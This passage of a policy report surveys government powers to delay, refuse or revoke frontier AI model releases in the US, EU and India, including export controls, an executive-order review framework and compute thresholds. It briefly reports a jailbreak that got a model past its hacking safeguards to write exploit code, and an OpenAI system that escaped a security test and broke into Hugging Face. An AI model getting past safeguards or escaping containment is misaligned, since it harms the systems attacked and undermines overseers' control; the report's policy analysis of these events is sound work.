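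Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order on the morning of a launch. The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination to do this, and can skip advance notice if the danger seems too imminent to wait. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, which the department itself conducts, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. Before it lapses, the Secretary may make a written finding and replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on a new finding. The company in the earlier example, which expected $30 million a week from its model, would lose about $193 million in the first 45 days.

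No court could review the provisional order during that time, unless the developer claimed that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, was unconstitutional. A company that believed the order was punishment for its chatbot's output would apparently have to wait for a final order, which a federal court in Washington could set aside as arbitrary or unlawful. The Secretary would have to publish final orders and send every order to Congress within three days.

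The bill would also take some power away from the government by making these orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who gave another reason, such as export control, could argue that the clause did not apply.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS concluded from a comparison running to June 2026 that the idea had lost support. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, revived the idea in Congress.

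The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that would cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, if a company offers them to others and earns at least $500 million a year from them. The company would have to be able to cut off users or turn the system off. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. A federal appeals court could then review the order. A company that disobeyed could have to pay $20 million a day.

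*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in one way, because the Secretary could act only after an incident outside testing and so could not stop a first release. But it is much broader in another, because covered incidents include not only those causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, but also any "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend. AI systems do this in small ways all the time. An official who wanted a reason to act against a particular company could probably find one, and the main obstacle would be the bill's proportionality requirement.

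### The December bills and the next Congress

Proposals for full approval returned in the second half of 2026. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the center-left think tank Third Way, called in August for mandatory vetting to determine whether frontier models are safe to release. By early December there were three bills or drafts with some power to block a model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

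- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, with independent organizations doing the testing. It is the only one of the three that sets up a full licensing system.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or public use. The Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.
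- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act asks for the least and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the July version with her, has not formally joined it.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden such laws on transparency, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as ones it would override.

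Few of these bills are likely to pass before the session ends. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators expected no movement on Kennedy's bill, a safety bill from Hawley or Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu, who is about to chair the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass shutdown powers by the end of the year. Bills that don't pass this session will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January 2027.

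The new Congress will be friendlier to approval and registration rules. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), WilmerHale counted 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats for the Democrats, with a few races undecided, and said it expects AI to top the agenda. But most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if all the Democrats agreed, they would therefore need Republican votes and probably President Trump's signature.

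Trump's position is harder to predict than it was in September. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what his administration already does, although its review under Executive Order 14409 is officially voluntary. That might make a licensing law easier for him to accept, but it might also make one unnecessary, since a statute would impose deadlines and court oversight on a power the White House now uses without either. A bill that combines disclosure duties with an emergency power seems more likely to pass than a licensing bill, because the July FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors, while the SAFE AI draft has one.

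### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the model for the other two. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally (provision reproduced by Counsel Stack). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving the government means to check their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later, possibly stricter rules.

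New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but would not have required officials to approve models in advance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after securing an agreement to amend it, and the amendments removed that ban. From January 1, 2027, large developers must register with the state, publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026 that registration had opened.

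Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual audit by an independent firm, a requirement that California and New York both considered and dropped. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July 2026 that SB 315 was the first state law to require this and that the audits would start in 2028.

None of these three laws lets an official block a model's release. A state attorney general can sue a company that breaks its duties and collect a fine, but a developer that publishes an honest account of an alarming model has complied. CSIS observed that the most burdensome state proposals had failed, while those close to existing company practice had become law.

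### The European Union

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives officials more power than any American statute. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. Either way, the developer can launch without waiting for approval.

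The Commission can act later, however. It can evaluate a model, demand access to it and, since August 2026, fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The EU's law is the only one discussed here that lets an authority take a general-purpose model off the market. CSIS notes that the EU's list of risks is longer than the American ones and includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Those risks concern what a chatbot says much more directly than weapons or cyberattacks do, so they leave the Commission more room for political judgment.

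A separate part of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides on welfare benefits. Providers must enter these systems in an EU database before selling them. The database is public except for entries on policing and migration. Registering is a formality, and most providers assess their own compliance. But some medical devices and biometric systems need a certificate from an outside body, which can keep a product off the market by refusing to issue one. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until December 2027 or later.

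### India's advisory of March 2024

In February 2024, an Indian user asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology, said publicly that the answer broke India's internet rules and criminal law. Google responded that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics and current events.

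On March 1 the ministry sent large internet platforms an advisory telling them to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users any AI model that was "under-testing" or unreliable, and to label such models as fallible. A general election was due to start in April, and the advisory also told platforms to ensure that their models did not threaten the integrity of elections. They had 15 days to report back.

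The advisory did not specify where companies should apply for permission, what test they had to pass or when they would get an answer. Since every chatbot makes mistakes, the ministry could have called any of them unreliable. Lawyers doubted that an advisory could create such a duty, and founders and investors complained that it would crush start-ups. Chandrasekhar said within days that the advisory was meant for large platforms, and described permission as a kind of insurance for companies against lawsuits from users. On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that kept the labelling requirement but dropped the requirements to get permission and submit a report.

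No company is known to have applied for permission, and none was refused. Google announced on March 12 that Gemini would decline many questions about the Indian election, but it had set out a similar policy for elections worldwide in December 2023, so the government's pressure may have played no part. The episode shows how quickly a complaint about one political answer can turn into a demand for prior approval, even in a country with competitive elections. It also shows how quickly a government may retreat when the demand has a weak legal basis and the industry objects in public.

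### Powers compared

In the table, "delay" means the authority can make a developer wait before releasing a model, "refuse" means it can forbid the release, and "revoke" means it can order a released model restricted or withdrawn. Fines and ordinary lawsuits do not count.

| Rule | Status | Receive information | Test | Delay | Refuse | Revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's agency (2023) | Proposal | Yes | Through auditors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
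| Licensing designs by Anderljung and colleagues, Salvador, and Smith (2023–24) | Proposals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Varies |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Proposal | Yes | Audits of applicants | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked in 2025 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Romney framework (2024) | Proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Bill | Yes | Yes | Until the developer complies | No | No |
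| OpenAI's blueprint (2026) | Proposal | Yes | Yes | Until the deadline | No | No |
| Great American AI Act (2026) | Draft | Yes | Through licensed auditors | No | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bill | Yes | Through licensed auditors | Emergencies only | Emergencies only | Emergencies only |
| FRONTIER Act, December 2026 | Revised bill | Yes | Through independent organizations | Dangerous models | Dangerous models | Unclear |
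| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Bill | Yes | No | No | No | After an incident |
| MONITOR Act (2026) | Bill | Yes | Through independent organizations | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act (2026) | Draft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Emergencies |
| California SB 53 | In force | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed; audits from 2028 | Yes | Through private auditors | No | No | No |
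| EU rules on models with systemic risk | In force | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| EU database of high-risk systems | Passed | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| EU certificates for some high-risk systems | Passed | Yes | Through outside bodies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| India's advisory of March 1, 2024 | Replaced after two weeks | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

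## How did the US government gain a say over model releases without a licensing law?

In June 2026 the US government forced two AI models off the market and slowed the launch of a third, although no American law requires developers to get a license before releasing a model. It used its power over exports against the first two, and the third model's developer agreed to a government request. By August the government had also completed an unpublished framework for reviewing models before release.

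### Mythos and the order of June 2

President Trump began his second term promising to free the AI industry from government rules. The White House changed course largely because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it withheld the model from the public because of the risk of cyberattacks and gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a coalition that uses the model for defense. OpenAI then offered its own cyber model to vetted customers, and Axios' *Exclusive* (2026) reported that both companies were working with federal agencies on who should get access. Officials therefore had some influence over access before Trump signed anything, although Anthropic itself made the first decision to hold a model back.

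By early May the White House was preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The same month, Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that large technology firms would let the government see their models for national security reasons. Trump postponed an executive order in May and signed it on June 2. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) noted that the signed version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, so the industry evidently had some influence too.

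Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, designates models by their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, the main American electronic spying agency, uses a classified benchmark to decide which ones are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model still in development will qualify. If the model qualifies, the order invites the developer to give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and to choose those partners together with officials. Early access is meant to let organizations such as power companies and hospitals use the model to fix their own systems first.

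The 30 days end when the trusted partners get access, though they are often described as the wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does. A developer that gave the government a model on September 1 could give the partners access on October 1 and still have no date for the public launch.

Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmark assessments, although the order makes most of the system voluntary. The lack of an opt-out matters less because the order gives the NSA no power to demand an unreleased model and attaches no legal duty to a designation.

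The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. This statement covers only that section, and a later clause expressly preserves the powers officials hold under other laws. Another clause says that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that felt pressured to delay a release could not sue based on the statement alone.

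### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on June 9. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a few Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon reportedly told the government about the jailbreak, according to Coleman (2026) in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*.

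At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Under its terms, the company had to apply for a license "until further notice" (Bloomberg, 2026) before giving either model to any foreign person, wherever that person was, including its own foreign staff. Americans could lawfully keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

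Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for particular exports, without a published rule for the whole industry. It cited a power to control emerging technologies and a rule against helping foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, called this use of the power unprecedented. The department had apparently never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. An Anthropic customer sued within weeks, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

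Lutnick had nearly complete discretion over the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The company had no published criteria to meet, and the letter set no end date for the restriction.

Anthropic disputed the danger and, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only orally. The company later tested the same task on eight other models, including small and old ones, and found that all of them could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic obviously wanted its product back, but its claim is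 specific enough for others to check. Officials may have had a different worry, which the tests do not settle. Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its safeguards, so officials may have feared that a small hole meant someone would soon find a bigger one.

### How Anthropic got the models back

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organizations listed in an annex to a second letter. That letter also recorded Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 the department lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the original letter.

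Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which the company trained to recognize the Amazon technique. The classifier blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic reported that testers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI office, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with the controls, since the department's own experts were apparently impressed by the safeguards in place when it restricted the model.

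Anthropic also made promises that went well beyond the jailbreak, including giving officials early access to future models and their safeguards, assigning staff to work alongside government testers, sharing its reports on attackers before publishing them, and setting aside computing power for government research. The company described these commitments as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals. Nobody outside the talks can say how many of them the government asked for.

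At least some of the promises became conditions. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported. The company therefore still had a reason to satisfy the department after the formal restriction ended. Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

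### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still offline. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to restrict the launch to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to limit a model before its release.

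OpenAI agreed and opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners on June 26, and Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), confirmed that the government had requested the limit and said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI said it had accepted the limit because this looked like the best way to reach a wider release within weeks.

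Over the next two weeks, CAISI tested the models while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Altman also talked with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), he described the talks as a "collaborative back and forth" and said the company had made many changes along the way. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9.

OpenAI and the White House have given different accounts of how the restriction ended. OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government's leadership, and a source told Axios the same. A White House official denied this in a statement to Axios' *Scoop* (July 8, 2026), saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that testing is voluntary and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. This is legally correct for GPT-5.6, because Commerce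 never placed it under a license requirement. But the denial is hard to reconcile with the events, since OpenAI had planned an open launch, limited it when asked, and opened it after the government was satisfied.

Anthropic had received a legal order and OpenAI only a request, but the effect on their customers was similar. Anthropic's public model was unavailable for 19 days, and OpenAI's was released 13 days late. OpenAI never said it feared an export-control letter too, but it did not need an explicit threat, because Commerce had shown two weeks earlier how quickly it could act against a company. Both companies had also filed confidentially to go public, according to Thomas and colleagues, which made a sudden conflict with the government especially expensive for them.

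### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. On August 3 the White House said it had met the deadline but would not describe the result. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the benchmarks and the thresholds for covered models are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but the White House has chosen not to release it.

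Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people officials briefed the next day. According to Axios' *Scoop* (August 4, 2026), it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose "national security risks", but it does not clearly define either term. It limits who may handle a model during the 30-day review and requires logs of their access. Officials from several agencies conduct the review together, and they encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Companies with less advanced systems will probably stay outside the process.

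If that account is accurate, the framework covers a broader range of risks than the order, which ties coverage to a test of cyber capabilities. "National security risks" could also include biological weapons, an addition many safety researchers would welcome, but without a definition the term could include much else.

The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, and it says nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that on August 4 officials told companies they were considering whether to add open models. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the process would not reach Chinese developers in any case, because it relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces". The same wish can lead American companies to follow the framework even though there is no penalty for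 refusing.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed a draft, and companies sent back edits. When the White House presented the final version, it did not let the companies photograph or scan it, so they had to rely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (September 9, 2026). Companies that were not invited knew even less about the review, and some people in the industry told Semafor that these companies might not volunteer for it as a result.

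Keeping a benchmark secret makes sense because a published test of hacking skills would help attackers see which abilities worry the government, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. But the government could publish the procedure, including the length of a review, the grounds for extending it and the official responsible for the decision, without revealing any test. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" in an interview with Fortune (2026). On September 9 a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release the framework, in a letter published by the group ARI (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

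Because the review is secret, the public lacks the facts to judge whether it works like a license. There is no public list of covered models, trusted partners or completed reviews, and no public record of how long each developer waited, so favoritism toward one company would be hard to detect.

### The September accord and the December deadlines

On September 29 Trump signed an accord at the White House with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, as well as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX. According to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), the text has fewer than 400 words, in which the companies promised internal controls on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, measures to keep their systems from hacking others "in unintended ways", an independent outside auditor, and a committee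 of each company's board to read the audit reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text suggests that lawmakers might later turn its steps into law, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly proposed and drafted the accord, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting without signing, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

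The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. They agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

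The accord does not give the government control over a release. The company chooses and pays the auditor, who examines whether the company's safety controls work and reports to its board. The board, which answers to shareholders, can ignore a bad report or act on it after the model is on sale. Suppose an auditor concludes in March that a developer's monitoring is poor, and the developer plans to launch a new model in April. The launch can go ahead under the accord, and no official has to approve it or even see the report. The government could have asked for a delay under the process that OpenAI went through in June, even before the auditor had written anything.

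The audits might still give officials some leverage later, because once the task force has a dated list of promises, it can publicly ask why a company missed one. But to stop a model, an official would need the export-control power or the company's agreement, as before the accord.

### The request to pause cryptography research

The New York Times reported that in early December the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages, and to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency (summarized by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, December 2026). The companies did not simply grant the request. Their models had found weaknesses in cryptographic methods, and they had told the government.

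In their reply of December 5, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The White House had already said, after the task force meeting on December 3, that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

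The episode is the best available evidence that a security agency's request is not always binding. Unlike with GPT-5.6, no product was waiting for a launch date, so the government could not make the companies lose sales by delaying. The companies also responded together, which made it harder to single one out. They gave the agency part of what it wanted by restricting the findings to fewer people, which serves much the same purpose as a pause. The statement came only days after the request became public, and the companies may have agreed to more in private or may do so later.

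### Licensing or consent?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. Without a statute, officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner sees the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later model. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, usually disagrees with Conner about regulation but has reached the same conclusion. He told Semafor that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the June order rests on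 broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

The administration says that companies cooperate by choice, and a fair amount of evidence supports this. Anthropic considered Mythos dangerous enough to withhold it two months before the government acted. In July an OpenAI system escaped during a security test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents involving its own models. The restrictions in June and July each lasted less than three weeks. Industry pressure shortened the review period, and the largest developers commented on the framework. Mayer Brown was skeptical of the legal theory but thought that the fear of foreign military intelligence using the models had a factual basis. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the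 same.

Anthropic agreed to early testing, and it believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in a statute. But it did not agree to the order that took its own models away, and it said on June 12 that the order did not meet that standard.

Critics also suspect that the government had other motives. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But the government's treatment of OpenAI does not fit a simple pattern of punishing enemies and rewarding friends. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump.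 The White House still asked OpenAI to hold back its model. OpenAI did receive a request rather than an order like Anthropic's, though one obvious reason is that GPT-5.6 had not yet been released.

For June and July, "de facto licensing" is the more accurate description. Anthropic needed an actual license, although under export law, and OpenAI waited for official consent that no law required. The companies' statements, the order's text and the quoted parts of Lutnick's letters establish these facts. The timing and OpenAI's own explanation strongly suggest that it agreed because of what had happened to Anthropic, but this is still an inference.

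The label is less certain for the period since August. The framework would be a testing service if companies could ignore it without consequence, but in effect a license if they were afraid to. To tell which it is, outsiders would need to know whether any developer has declined a review or released a covered model against official advice, and what happened to that developer afterward.

### Political content and the "woke AI" order

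An earlier executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, is the clearest link between the Trump administration's AI policy and the content of models' answers, though it does not deal with model releases. Trump signed it in July 2025. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and it treats diversity, equity and inclusion as the main example of an ideology that distorts answers. Agencies must write these principles into their contracts, and a vendor that violates them can lose its contract.

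The order governs what the government buys. A developer that does not sell to federal agencies can ignore it, and one that does could sell them a separate version. But maintaining two versions costs money, and "ideologically neutral" is a vague standard, so a company that wants federal contracts may find it easier to adjust the model that everyone uses.

No release in the United States is known to have depended on a model's political content. The concerns officials raised about Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were about security, and the one change a company has described in detail, Anthropic's classifier, affects requests about software flaws. The accord's promises also concern safety. Conner writes that it is "easy to imagine" the administration secretly demanding changes to political answers as a condition of release, but he does not report a case.

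That is some reassurance, though public reviews would provide more. Users can easily notice a new classifier because Fable 5 displays a notice when it blocks a request and passes it to an older model. But a developer that softened its model's answers about the president during a 30-day review would have no reason to announce the change, and there would be no earlier public version to compare. The people best placed to reveal that the government had demanded such a change may be reluctant to do so, because their companies will soon have another model to release.

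The NSA's benchmark is hard to use for political ends, because a model's opinions do not affect whether it can break into a network. The reported phrase "national security risks" is more open to political use, since an official could apply it to a chatbot that gives frank answers about an American military operation. The companies that have seen the framework found no definition in it that would rule this out.

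## What escapes an approval requirement?

An approval requirement applies only to models that someone has to submit, and much AI development falls outside it. The American review, for instance, leaves out open-weight models. How much a gap matters depends on the government's goal. Officials trying to prevent a disaster have to review nearly every dangerous model, since an attacker needs only one, but they can influence what the public reads by reviewing just the few chatbots that most people use. Most gaps therefore weaken safety more than they weaken political control.

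### Open-weight and foreign models

Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so an authority can easily be too late to control it. A developer may publish the weights before the approval requirement takes effect, or from a country that has no such requirement. If the authority approves a release and later regrets it, revoking the approval affects only the developer and the companies that openly host the model.

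A foreign developer with no staff or customers in a country has little reason to apply for a license there. The government can block the developer's website, but a criminal abroad can still use the model to attack a hospital inside the country.

Refusing to license one company's model may only delay the danger, because open-weight models may catch up. The best open-weight model for hacking in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If that lag holds, keeping a closed model off the market because of its hacking skills would delay the danger by roughly half a year. The delay can be worthwhile, since power companies and hospitals could use it to repair their systems, but it is much less protection than a license seems to offer.

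So far the gap has not visibly increased harm to ordinary people. Epoch AI also found in October that American adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than they were in June, when Anthropic launched Fable 5. But four months is a short time, and the figure covers only individuals, so it is weak evidence about attacks on companies or power grids.

These gaps weaken political control less, at least in China. Someone in Shanghai with a good computer can download a foreign model and ask it anything, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) will probably never know. But most people install an app, and the app stores check for filings. A democracy that pressured its own developers would have a harder time, because it could not easily block foreign chatbots. Users who noticed that American models no longer answered questions on some subject could switch to a foreign one.

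### Use inside companies and laboratories

An approval requirement that applies only at release does not cover models a company has not released. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that Anthropic had three such models by December 2026, dating from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

These models can cause harm without being released. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in a security test. California's SB 53 requires companies to report serious incidents, but the state said this one did not meet the law's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury, which probably explains the decision. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen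 the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In November the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

Companies have begun to offer some information voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that outsiders cannot see what happens inside these labs. It proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk staff. These steps could help the public judge the danger, but they give officials no power to stop anything.

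The internal-use gap is mainly a safety problem, since the public never talks to an internal model. It also slightly reduces the government's leverage, because a developer waiting for approval can use the finished model for its own research, which offsets some of the lost sales. The delay may make the safety problem worse, because the most capable models then spend longer where only their developer can see them.

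China exempts AI that companies and universities do not offer to the public. This barely reduces the CAC's control over information, because their staff are a small audience. The exemption makes less sense for safety, because a small biology laboratory could do more damage with a capable model than a million people using a public chatbot, yet the rule covers only the chatbot. A research exemption is also easy to interpret too broadly, since frontier developers routinely use their models for research.

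### Why compute thresholds age

American laws and bills on frontier models mostly define them by the number of training operations, usually with a threshold of 10^26.

A licensing threshold of 10^26 training operations already looks too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed on December 4 that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A license required only above the threshold would not have covered them. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says that many of the models used considerably fewer operations and that the count includes the later stages of training. A reply to the post points out that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may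 well have used more.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then modeled capability as

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is the number of training operations and k measures how much extra computation helps. The term b stands for the quality of the methods, so it rises when researchers find better ones. From three families of Meta's Llama models, the researchers estimated k at 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To reach the same C a year later, a developer can therefore divide F by e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6.

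After two years the factor is 6 × 6, or 36, so a model that takes 10^26 operations in December 2026 would take about 2.8 × 10^24 in December 2028. The table shows this figure and the extremes of the researchers' range.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after two years | Time until the model falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 |
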